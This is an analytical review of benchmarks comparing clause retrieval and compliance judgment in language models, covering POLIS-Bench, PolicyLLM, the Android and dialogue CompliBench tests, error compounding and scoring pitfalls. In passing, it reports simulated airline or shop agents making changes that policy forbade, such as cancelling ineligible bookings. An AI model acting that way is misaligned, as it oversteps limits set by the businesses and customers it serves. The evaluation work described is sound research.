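# Why compliance judgment with boundary conditions is harder for language models than clause retrieval

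## What the two tasks ask of a model

Large language models now do a good deal of work with written rules, such as statutes, contracts, company policies and terms of service. Much of this work takes one of three forms. In clause retrieval, a model finds and returns the passage that bears on a question. In solution generation, it writes a plan or an answer that a policy permits, such as a procedure by which an agency could pay out a grant. In compliance judgment, it decides whether a given case satisfies or violates a set of clauses. Its verdict may be compliant, non-compliant or, if a needed fact is missing, undetermined. Its stated grounds are the rules, facts and intermediate findings it gives to support the verdict.

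A model can return the right clause and still decide the case wrongly. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that judgment was the hardest of the three tasks in *POLIS-Bench*, their test on government policies. They suspected that the reason was boundary conditions, the parts of a rule that mark where it starts or stops applying.

### Where a rule starts and stops

An invented rule has most kinds of boundary condition in one sentence:

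> A company must report within 72 hours any incident affecting 500 or more customers, unless it had encrypted the data, except where the intruder also took the key.

The 500 is a numerical threshold. The 72 hours are a deadline, which requires more than a threshold does because someone has to fix a start and an end before counting the hours. "Incident" and "customer" depend on definitions, which drafters tend to put elsewhere in the document. A scope limit restricts a rule to certain people, places or periods. For example, page one of this document might limit the rule to companies licensed in the country. Encryption is an exception, and the stolen key is an exception to that exception, which restores the duty.

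Real breach laws contain the same parts, though not all in one place. Article 33 of the United Kingdom's data protection regulation, *Notification of a personal data breach to the Commissioner*, sets a limit of 72 hours, where feasible, from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. The US health department's *Breach Notification Rule* sets a threshold of 500 or more individuals and allows at most 60 days to report. Encryption can remove the British duty to tell the people affected, under *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* (2016). The California Legislature's *AB 2828* (2016) requires disclosure even when the data was encrypted, if the intruder also acquired the key and the business reasonably believes the key could make the data readable. The business's belief is a further condition inside an exception to an exception.

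### From the clause to the verdict

Take a case under the invented rule. An intruder copies a company's encrypted database, which holds the records of exactly 500 customers, and takes the key too. The company files its report 71 hours later. If the question is which clause deals with reporting, a model that returns the sentence above has finished. Retrieval can be harder than this, since the governing clauses, meaning all the clauses that someone needs to decide the case, include the definition of "incident" and the scope limit on page one. But the task still ends once the model has returned them. Judgment has about six findings to go:

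1. Copying a database counts as an "incident" at a company of the kind the rule covers.
2. The incident affected at least 500 customers.
3. No more than 72 hours passed before the report.
4. The company had encrypted the data, so the exception comes into play.
5. The intruder took the key, so the exception falls away.
6. Put together, these findings mean that the duty applied and the company met it.

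Some of these are harder than they look. The wording "500 or more" includes this company, but "more than 500" would exclude it. The invented rule doesn't specify when the clock starts, so if the company noticed the theft ten hours after it happened, a report made 71 hours after discovery comes 81 hours after the theft. Retrieval only supplies the material for this work. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of decisions under written rules, divides the work into four abilities: working out what the rules require and when they apply, deciding whether the evidence supports each condition, contradicts it or leaves it open, combining the results with the exceptions, and stating grounds that someone else can check.

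Now change the facts. The company had encrypted the data in every row of the table.

| Customers | Hours to report | Key | Does the duty apply? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 71 | taken | yes | compliant |
| 499 | 71 | taken | no | compliant |
| 500 | 71 | safe | no | compliant |
| 500 | 73 | taken | yes | non-compliant |
| 499 | 73 | taken | no | compliant |
| 500 | 73 | safe | no | compliant |

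For the company in the top row, which reports after 71 hours, only a delay to 73 hours changes the verdict. Losing a customer or keeping the key safe removes the duty, but the company had met it anyway. If the company reports after 73 hours, either of those two changes makes it compliant instead of non-compliant. Whether a fact matters therefore depends on the other findings. The same is true of a missing fact. If nobody knows whether the intruder took the key, the company that reported after 71 hours is still compliant, but the verdict on the one that took 73 hours is undetermined.

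The relevant clause is the same in all of these cases, so a retrieval test would give them all the same reference answer (the answer scored as correct). A judgment test that uses cases near the rule's boundaries needs reference answers that differ from case to case, and a model that answers based on how a case looks overall will get some of them wrong.

### Six steps at 95%

The simplest explanation for a gap between the tasks is arithmetic. Suppose that a model gets each of the six findings right 95% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that the verdict is right only if all six findings are. Then the share of correct verdicts is

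0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

At the same reliability per step, retrieving a single clause, counted as one step, succeeds 95% of the time. The compliance judgment's success rate is 21 points lower, even though none of its steps is harder than the retrieval.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to work out how long a chain of steps a model can carry out. With accuracy p at each step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%. Raising accuracy by four percentage points therefore makes the chain about five times as long. If a verdict depends on six findings and must be correct 95% of the time, each finding can be wrong only 0.85% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse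 Intermediate Results?*, derive the same threshold, 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N) for N steps and a tolerated failure rate δ, for systems that check each intermediate result before building on it.

The 74% is only an illustration, partly because errors correlate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long running sum and planted mistakes in the record of their earlier answers. The more mistakes they planted, the worse the models did on later steps, although reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were largely unaffected. When errors cluster in the same cases, more of the other cases are free of error. In the extreme case, where all six findings are either right or wrong together, the model gets 95% of cases right. Multiplying is always valid if each factor is the accuracy of a step given that the earlier steps were right, but using 95% for every factor assumes that the errors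 are independent.

Errors can also cancel. A model that overlooks both the encryption and the stolen key will correctly conclude that the duty applies. One failed condition can also settle a case. With 40 customers affected there is no duty to report, so a model that recognizes this can be wrong about the hours, the encryption or the key and still reach the right verdict. Zhao and colleagues give an example with two answers that both correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had excused it; the other notes the waiver and rejects the claim because the contract did not cover it. If only the verdict is scored, both answers get the same score. If half of the chains with an error still reached the right verdict, the 74% would become 87%.

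The number of steps is partly a choice. Splitting the deadline into "when did the clock start" and "how many hours passed" makes seven findings, which gives 70%. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute a more extreme version of the argument, in which every word-sized piece of a model's output carries its own independent risk, so any long answer is almost certain to fail. They hold that reliability depends on a handful of decision points. The six findings are meant as decision points of that kind, but nobody has shown that a model's errors fall neatly into these six.

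Multiplying a model's accuracies on the individual steps gave a fair first estimate of its accuracy on the whole question in *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), though the estimate was somewhat low. *Omanic* tested models on general-knowledge questions that need four linked steps, scoring them on each step (with the earlier answers supplied) and on the whole question. When it reasoned step by step, GPT-5.4 scored 93.8%, 95.7%, 92.7% and 79.6% on the four steps. The product is 66%, and its actual score on the full questions was 71%. The product was also too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by six and seven points. The questions had four answer options, so models will sometimes have chosen the right one by luck after getting a step wrong.

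They also found that, without step-by-step reasoning, models that answered all four single questions correctly still got only about 60% of the corresponding full questions right. This suggests that combining the findings is itself difficult.

### What the scores measure

Retrieval tests usually report recall and precision. Recall is the share of needed items that a system found, and precision is the share of found items that were needed. If three clauses govern an incident and a system returns ten passages that include all three, its recall is 100% and its precision is 30%. Judgment tests usually report accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference answers.

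Which task looks harder can depend on the metric. In COLIEE, a yearly competition in legal text processing, one task asks systems to find the relevant articles of the Japanese Civil Code and use them to answer a yes/no question. The best run reported in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) answered 78 of 82 questions correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Its recall was 100%, which makes retrieval look like the easier half of the task. But its F2 score, which combines precision and recall and gives recall more weight, was only 0.22, which makes retrieval look much harder. The F2 score was low because the run returned many articles it did not need along with all the relevant ones. A system that returned twenty articles when the question needed one would score about the same, with full recall, 5% precision and an F2 of 0.21.

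*PolicyGuard* (2026) reports a small trial in which models had to flag breaches of company policy in five confidentiality agreements. The models had high recall but low precision because they called too many things non-compliant. Supplying the relevant paragraphs helped up to about three paragraphs and hardly at all beyond that, with an F1 score (which weights precision and recall equally) of around 40 out of 100. *PolicyGuard* attributes the difficulty more to turning loose legal wording into checkable conditions than to locating the text.

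All these measures depend on the quality of the reference answers. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), a statute search system scored 83% against a list of unemployment-law provisions compiled by the US Department of Labor. Many of its apparent false positives were valid provisions that the department had left out, and counting them as correct raised the score to 92%. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) points out that an ordinary benchmark also records a success when a model gives the right legal answer but cites the wrong provision. To distinguish retrieval errors from judgment errors, a test has to score both retrieval and judgment on the same question. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) does this for criminal law. It counts a wrong answer based on the supplied passages as a retrieval error if the system failed to fetch the marked passage, and as a reasoning error if the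 system fetched it. If the model made something up, the answer counts as a hallucination instead.

Free-text answers are often graded by another language model, called an LLM judge. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it is given. Butler and Butler gave theirs a reference answer and a short list of yes/no criteria, and found it right 99% of the time in their own review. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested judges without a reference answer on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations with an airline or a shop. On a second reading, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 conversations the agent had made a change that policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel, and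 the judge passed at least 10 of them. Once the strongest judge had the policy document, it caught all 11 but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

The settings differ too much to compare the 99% directly with the 56.2%, but a difference like this is to be expected, because a judge with a reference answer only has to compare two texts. Without one, it has to do the compliance judgment itself and will presumably make mistakes in the same places as the models it grades.

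### Why 60% is not always 60%

Chance level is the score that guessing would get. It is 50% on a yes/no question if half the cases are compliant, 33% with three equally common verdicts, and 1% for a system that has to pick one clause out of 100. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of industrial knowledge with several question formats, corrects its scores for chance because a score of 0.5 is better than guessing when chance level is 0.25 but not when it is 0.5.

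The usual correction measures how much of the distance from guessing to perfection a model has covered. With accuracy a and chance level b, it is

(a − b) / (1 − b).

A model that scores 60% on balanced yes/no verdicts has covered (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.20, or one fifth, of the distance from chance to a perfect score. A model that picks the right clause out of 100 in 60% of cases has covered (0.60 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.60, of that distance. Reporting 60% for both tasks would therefore hide a large gap, and a model could even score somewhat higher on judgment than on retrieval while doing worse on judgment relative to chance.

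If 70% of the cases in a test are compliant, a program that always answers "compliant" scores 70%, while a coin flip scores only 50% on average. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) therefore sets the chance level at the accuracy of the best constant answer, so that a model that ignores its input can never score above zero. Models do give constant answers in practice. On another COLIEE task, with the relevant articles already supplied, Ngo and colleagues ran the same model with two prompts. It got 88% of the yes/no questions right when the prompt contained worked examples, but exactly 50% when it contained strict step-by-step instructions. They suspect that the instructions made the model answer "incorrect" by default.

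Correcting for chance removes only the benefit of guessing, so it cannot make the two tasks equally hard. Using 1% as the chance rate for retrieval also overstates the system's skill if most of the 100 clauses are about unrelated subjects. If a plain keyword search can discard all but four, chance is effectively 25%, and a score of 60% is a little under half of the way from chance to a perfect score. The difficulty of retrieval depends on the hard negatives, the passages that resemble the right one but don't bear on the case, just as the difficulty of judgment depends on how many cases are close to a threshold, such as those with 499 customers or 73 hours.

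## A test on government policies that compares retrieval, drafting and judgment

The claim that compliance judgment is the hardest of the three tasks comes from POLIS-Bench, which Yang and colleagues released in November 2025. They collected recent government policies in Chinese and English and had a language model write three types of question from each policy: clause retrieval and interpretation, solution generation, and compliance judgment. They held back 558 of the resulting 3,058 items for testing and ran seven reasoning models and four ordinary chat models on them.

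POLIS-Bench supplies the relevant policy text with each question, so the models never search a collection of documents. On a retrieval question, a model has to find the answer in that text and also explain what the passage means. This is easier than finding a clause among hundreds. All three kinds of question therefore test reading, and the retrieval scores don't measure how well a search system would do.

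Yang and colleagues scored each answer on semantic similarity and accuracy. Semantic similarity measures how close the answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer. For accuracy, an LLM judge compares the answer with the reference and labels it correct or incorrect. The judge is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model made by Alibaba, and its prompt includes a few graded examples. Because the answers are free text, guessing would score almost zero on every task, so the accuracies need no correction for chance.

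Similarity and accuracy were only weakly correlated across the 11 models (about −0.15). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest similarity (0.71) and the lowest accuracy (0.40), while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest accuracy (0.77) with a similarity of 0.65. Yang and colleagues suspect that some open models get high similarity scores by repeating the policy's wording without answering the question. If so, these models found the right text and still failed, even on retrieval questions. On the English retrieval questions, Llama-3.1-8B again had the highest similarity and the lowest accuracy.

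### The scores, model by model

Yang and colleagues reported a mean judgment accuracy of 0.56 for Chinese policies and 0.60 for English ones, the lowest of the three tasks in both languages. The bottom row of this table averages the accuracies their appendix lists for every model on every task.

| Model | Type | Chinese: retrieval | Chinese: generation | Chinese: judgment | English: retrieval | English: generation | English: judgment |
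|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | reasoning | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| o3 | reasoning | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | reasoning | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
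| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | chat | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | chat | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | chat | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Mean | | 0.585 | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.652 | 0.647 | 0.605 |

In English, judgment scores 4.7 points below retrieval and 4.3 below solution generation. The gaps are much smaller in Chinese, at 2.2 and 0.6 points. Without DeepSeek-R1, judgment and solution generation in Chinese would both score 0.542.

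In English, 8 of the 11 models scored lower on judgment than on retrieval. In Chinese, 6 did, and 2 scored the same on both. Six models scored lower on judgment than on both retrieval and drafting in English, but only o3 did in Chinese.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the gap with the English scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, which they give as 0.74 on retrieval, 0.67 on solution generation and 0.56 on judgment. The 0.67 is mistakenly the model's similarity score. Its accuracy on solution generation was 0.75, so the drop from solution generation to judgment is larger than their figures show. The model's gap between retrieval and judgment is also far from typical. The English differences between these two tasks add up to 52 points over the 11 models, of which this model accounts for 18 and o4-mini for another 11.

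Splitting the models by type makes the pattern harder to explain. On Chinese policies, the reasoning models averaged 0.60 on retrieval, 0.64 on solution generation and 0.61 on judgment, so they did no worse on judgment than on retrieval. The chat models fell from 0.56 on retrieval to 0.49 on judgment, though they did even worse on solution generation, at 0.45. On English policies, it was the reasoning models that dropped, from 0.69 on retrieval to 0.62 on judgment, while the chat models stayed almost flat, at 0.59 and 0.58. If judgment were harder for some general reason, one would expect the same type of model to struggle in both languages.

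### How precise the scores are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a right-or-wrong score as

√(s(1 − s)/n),

where s is the score and n the number of questions. If the 558 test questions divide evenly among three tasks and two languages, each score in the table depends on about 93 questions. For a score of 0.56 the standard error is then 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.66.

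The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap between retrieval and judgment has to reach about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance. Of the 22 gaps (11 models in two languages), only Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking's 18-point gap in English is that large. But with 22 comparisons, about one gap would reach 14 points by chance even if the two tasks were equally hard.

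Averaging over 11 models reduces the uncertainty less than averaging over independent results would, because all the models answered the same questions. If the judgment questions happened to be hard, every model's score would drop together, so the "8 of 11" does not amount to eight independent results. If the models' errors were unrelated, the difference between the two task means would have a standard error of about 0.02. If all the models failed on the same questions, it would stay at 0.07. The English gap of 4.7 points is therefore between 0.7 and 2.2 standard errors from zero, and the Chinese gap of 2.2 points is at most about one. To compare two models, Miller recommends taking the difference question by question, which is more sensitive because variation in difficulty cancels out. This doesn't work for comparing two tasks, since they have different questions.

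The true uncertainty could be larger for two reasons. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Questions on the same policy are also not fully independent. A model that misreads a policy may get several of them wrong, so each one adds less information than a question on a new policy would.

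This matters more when questions from one source are more alike. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, uses a standard formula from survey research. It multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source. For school mathematics problems made from templates, ρ was 0.74. Scores on 100 problems varied by 2.7 points from draw to draw when every problem came from its own template, but by 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. For programming tasks from shared software projects, ρ was about 0.04, and taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the variation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Questions about one policy are probably less alike than mathematics problems made from one template. If four of the questions behind a score came from each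 policy and ρ were 0.2, the standard error would grow from 0.05 to about 0.063.

The judge model is a further source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate the safety of chatbot answers and found that the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result. In two applications, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been because they ignored the choice of judge and prompt. Yang and colleagues used a single judge with one prompt template and ran each question once. A judge equally strict about everything would lower all three task scores without changing their order, so Messing's figures don't apply directly to the gap between tasks. But a judge stricter about judgment answers than about the others would produce a gap even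 if the models were equally good at all three tasks.

A rerun with more questions could settle some of this, but it couldn't include all the same models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with the largest gap, as retired on February 19, 2026, and requests to it now fail. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT the same month but kept them available to developers at that time. The tested models are now at least a generation old, and today's models might show a different order.

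### Whether the reference answers are to blame

*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, points out that a good legal answer may legitimately differ from the reference. This could explain why a judge might be stricter about judgment answers. Suppose a company applies for a grant after the deadline and from outside the eligible region. The reference answer rejects the application because it was late, and a model rejects it because of the region. The model's answer is right, but a judge that only compares the two texts may mark it wrong. This is less likely on a retrieval question, because the reference answer stays close to the policy's wording and any correct answer will resemble it.

 

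*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, on short factual questions, judges that see only a reference answer give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging the scores of several judges doesn't help if they all make the same error. *SoK* recommends checking each answer against criteria that the examiners set in advance.

The POLIS-Bench scores offer limited support for this suspicion. Narrow references should affect solution generation most, since there are usually many acceptable ways to write a plan. Yet in English the models scored about as well on it as on retrieval (0.647 and 0.652). In Chinese they scored lower on it than on retrieval, but only because of the chat models. Yang and colleagues list calibrating the judge against experts' grading criteria as future work.

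### The explanation by boundary conditions

Yang and colleagues believe that judgment is harder because questions about boundary conditions make a model process more context and carry out complex chains of reasoning. This is plausible, and the arithmetic of six findings at 95% each supports it. But their experiment could not test this explanation because they did not vary the boundary conditions. A test would need pairs of cases that differ only in a boundary condition, such as 499 customers in one and 500 in the other, or a set of judgment questions with and without exceptions. Comparing whole task types cannot separate the effect of boundary conditions from the effects of other differences, including the wording of the questions and the length of the reference answers. Yang and colleagues propose "harder, boundary-heavy cases" for future versions.

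The amount of context is unlikely to explain why judgment is harder than retrieval here. The researchers cut long policies into segments before writing the questions, which limits how much a model has to read for any task, so the test doesn't measure the effects of long inputs.

Two pairs of closely related chat and reasoning models allow a rough check of the claim about reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 shares its base model with DeepSeek-V3. If judgment depends more on chains of reasoning than the other tasks do, the reasoning models should improve most on judgment.

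| Gain from reasoning, in points | Retrieval | Generation | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Chinese | +2 | +28 | +6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, English | +13 | +22 | −1 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | +23 | +36 | +29 |
| DeepSeek, English | +21 | +16 | +21 |

The thinking mode improves solution generation the most in three of the four rows. In the fourth, judgment and retrieval tie for the largest gain. The thinking mode made no difference to Claude's English judgments, which is why its gap there is so large. Each figure has a standard error of about seven points, so the exact values mean little, but there is no sign that reasoning helps judgment more than the other tasks.

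The question format also limits what the scores can show about verdicts. The judgment items are open questions that the models answer in prose. A model that reaches the right conclusion can still lose the point for adding a false detail, and readers can't tell from the score whether that happened or the conclusion was wrong.

One of the paper's two case studies shows such a detail. The question required a model to recognize what information the policy left out. The policy mentioned "compliance requirements" without elaborating, and both Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B added a requirement, "data privacy compliance". This is a failure at the boundary of a rule, since a company that relied on the answer would try to meet a condition that doesn't exist. But the error was to add a detail the policy didn't specify, and it involved no threshold, exception or long chain of reasoning. Both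 models are also among the smallest in the test.

The other case study, a solution generation item, concerns Article 23 of a policy on popularizing science. The question was which measures technology enterprises must take. Under the article, they "shall" carry out activities for the public but are only encouraged to open their laboratories and production lines. A fine-tuned model answered by quoting the sentence about what is encouraged. Yang and colleagues present this as an improvement because the model quoted the text directly instead of summarizing it. But the answer presents an encouraged measure as a required one, which is a boundary error. In this case, at least, they valued closeness to the source over a correct reading of the duty.

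### A later test with the opposite order

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *PolicyLLM*, with about 21,000 questions on Chinese and US government policies and 11 models, several of them also tested on POLIS-Bench. The questions have three levels: memorization of facts such as dates and terms, understanding of a policy's aims and institutions, and application to concrete situations. Average scores rose with the level, from 51% on memorization to 74% on application for Chinese policies, and from 54% to 70% for US ones. Many models scored above 75% on calculations based on a policy and on choosing the right action in a scenario, the task closest to compliance judgment.

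This doesn't refute Yang and colleagues, because memorization is a different task from retrieval. Bao and colleagues attribute the low scores to facts that models store unreliably during training, and a model with the document in its prompt would not have that problem. The scoring also differs, since the first two levels consist of multiple-choice and true/false questions, while the third includes open questions with partial credit. Still, four experts who answered a sample of 120 questions with the policies at hand also did better on application (90%) than on memorization (82%). In some sets of questions, then, applying a rule is evidently no harder than looking something up.

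Some of the errors involve conditions in a rule. In one scenario, a model recommended immediately dismissing a volunteer who had broken the rules, although the policy required a series of disciplinary steps first. In another, a model failed to compute a quota for rural funding even though it had all the necessary figures.

Bao and colleagues also found that scores depend on which model writes the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 84% on questions that three models wrote together, 89% when Qwen-3 wrote them alone and 49% when GPT-4o did. A language model also wrote the questions in POLIS-Bench. If its retrieval questions were clearer than its judgment questions, that alone would lower the judgment scores.

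### What fine-tuning did to the gap

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the small models on the POLIS-Bench training items. With both languages combined, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.55 to 0.96 on retrieval, from 0.53 to 0.95 on solution generation and from 0.51 to 0.96 on judgment. This closed its gap between retrieval and judgment, and the 8-billion-parameter model far outscored DeepSeek-R1, the best of the original 11 models at 0.77. The other fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved from 0.45 to about 0.73 overall.

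Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, and it scored 36.87% both before and after the fine-tuning. Its judgment accuracy rose by 45 points without any gain in reasoning on that test, which appears to weaken the idea that judgment needs stronger reasoning. Science questions are a poor measure of how well a model reads policies, but the result suggests that Qwen3-8B could learn much of what it lacked from a few thousand examples.

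That could be skill at judging or knowledge of what the test rewards, such as how much to include in an answer and when to stop. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes training on a test's questions, which is cheating, from training on the kind of task it contains, which is legitimate but makes scores hard to compare. A model that has practised the task can outscore a more capable one that hasn't. But imitating the reference answers does not seem to have been enough here. The DeepSeek model's similarity scores rose to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B's only to 0.67, yet Qwen3-8B ended up far more accurate.

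The split between training and test items is a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues divided the items at random, although several items came from the same policy. If each policy had yielded just one question of each type, the chance that a test question's two companions from the same policy were also in the test set would be about (558/3,058)², or 3%. The other 97% of test questions would concern a policy that also appeared in the training data, possibly with a reference answer based on the same clause.

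Such overlap is a form of leakage, in which information about the test reaches the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers and in some cases leading to wildly overoptimistic conclusions. Leakage doesn't always change the result much. Qiu's first split of the mathematics problems put versions of nearly all the original questions on both sides, but after a clean split the main estimate moved only from 0.73 to 0.74. In POLIS-Bench, the prompt includes the passage, so having seen the policy before helps less than it would in a test of memory.

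Bao and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping all questions about a policy on the same side of the split. Their gains were much smaller. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 43.3% to 46.3%, and a version with separate modules for the three levels reached 48.9%. Part of the difference may come from the multiple-choice format, in which a model can't improve its score by learning how a good answer should read. Splitting POLIS-Bench by policy and repeating the fine-tuning would show how much of the 0.96 depends on familiar policies, and whether judgment still catches up with retrieval on new ones.

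## Finding and judging scored on the same material: app code, customer service and legal tasks

In POLIS-Bench, models scored lower on compliance judgment than on retrieval and drafting, but only by a few points. If judging is harder in general, the same order should appear in tests that other researchers built from other material, but it appears in only some of them. One test on customer-service instructions roughly agrees with POLIS-Bench, and in another the order depends on the model. The order is reversed in a test on app code and in a well-known collection of legal tasks, although in the legal tasks the models had to remember the rules instead of finding them in a text.

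Two of these tests share the name CompliBench, although different people built them. One deals with Android apps and the other with call-centre dialogue.

### Android apps and three privacy laws

Zhang, Ran and Tang (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?*, built the Android CompliBench from public code. Some of the projects, such as AndroidSpyApp and Rafel Rat, are plainly not ordinary apps, judging by their names. A model proposed which articles of Brazil's LGPD, Singapore's PDPA or Canada's PIPEDA each piece of code might violate, and annotators confirmed, corrected or rejected the proposals.

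The two tasks imitate an auditor's work. In the first, retrieval and localisation, a model locates the problem by going from the file to the module (roughly, the file's main component) and then to the line. In the second, judgment, a model sees a short piece of code and lists every article the code violates. Zhang and colleagues combined several measures into one score between 0 and 1 for each task.

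| Model | Retrieval and localisation | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.06 | 0.39 |

All six models scored higher on judgment than on localisation, both overall and on each of the three laws. Zhang and colleagues conclude that localisation is the bottleneck.

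The conclusion that locating is harder than judging is doubtful because the models never searched for anything. The prompt for the retrieval task already named the file, module or line and included a little context, and the model replied with a list of articles. Both tasks therefore ask for the same kind of answer, and the main difference is how much of the relevant code the model sees. A file name with a few structural hints is less informative than the code itself. The models also tended to rank the right articles higher when the prompt pointed to a line than when it pointed to a whole file, which suggests that matching code to the law is easier with the exact code in view.

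The two scores also use different measures. The retrieval score combines the results for files, modules and lines with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. A model that scored 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on the three levels would have an ordinary average of 0.40 but a harmonic mean of 0.22, and a penalty for unevenness would lower it further. One of the measures is the share of violated articles that the model ranks first. If the code violates two articles, even a perfect ranking gets only 0.5.

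The judgment scoring is more lenient than the retrieval scoring. One judgment measure treats each article as a separate yes/no label and counts the correct labels. The Canadian data includes nine articles, and a piece of code violates about 1.6 of them on average, so a model that returned an empty list would get about 82% of the labels right but score zero on the retrieval measures. This difference may affect the results for o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose retrieval scores are oddly low for reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues limited every reply to 2,048 tokens (word-sized pieces of text), and a reasoning model can use up that many before it answers.

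The judgment task also leaves out the most important decision, whether the code violates any provision at all. Every piece of code violates at least one article, so the model only has to work out which ones. The overall results are also inconsistent, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first in the table with 0.33, but GPT-4o ranks first in the summary of findings with 0.541.

### Customer service, turn by turn

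*COMPLIBENCH* (Jingbo Yang, Guanyu Yao and colleagues, 2026), a dialogue benchmark, contains 318 simulated conversations between a customer and a call-centre agent: 85 with an airline, 111 in healthcare and 122 in insurance. On average, the agent speaks 16.6 times per conversation and breaks a guideline in 3.7 of those turns.

The tested model reads the conversation and the company's guidelines. Some guidelines apply throughout, such as showing empathy. Others are steps in a workflow, such as booking a flight, or apply only under a condition, such as transferring customers who ask for a human. The model must name the guideline that governs each of the agent's turns and decide whether the agent violated that guideline.

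The researchers planted violations by replacing about 30% of the workflow steps with versions that contradict the originals. In half of the conversations, they also replaced one conditional guideline in the same way. A simulated agent followed the altered versions, while the tested model saw the originals. The replacements had to contradict the originals, not just differ from them, because an agent told to offer only two options still complies with a guideline to offer at most three. The researchers also favoured alterations that another model had failed to detect, which made the violating turns harder to identify.

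Jingbo Yang and colleagues report three metrics:

- Guideline accuracy covers only the compliant turns. The model must name the right guideline and also recognize that the turn is compliant.
- Violation detection covers only the violating turns. The model must flag the violation, and it doesn't matter which guideline it names.
- Conversation accuracy is the share of conversations in which the model gets both the guideline and the verdict right for every turn.

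The table averages each metric over the three industries.

| Model | Guideline accuracy | Violation detection | Conversation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 94% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 87% | 85% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 87% | 30% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77% | 90% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 54% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 29% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 88% | 88% | 46% |

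GPT-5 fits the POLIS-Bench order, with a gap of 11 points between naming the guideline and detecting the violation, and GPT-4o has a gap of more than 30 points. But Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 had the opposite order in all three industries.

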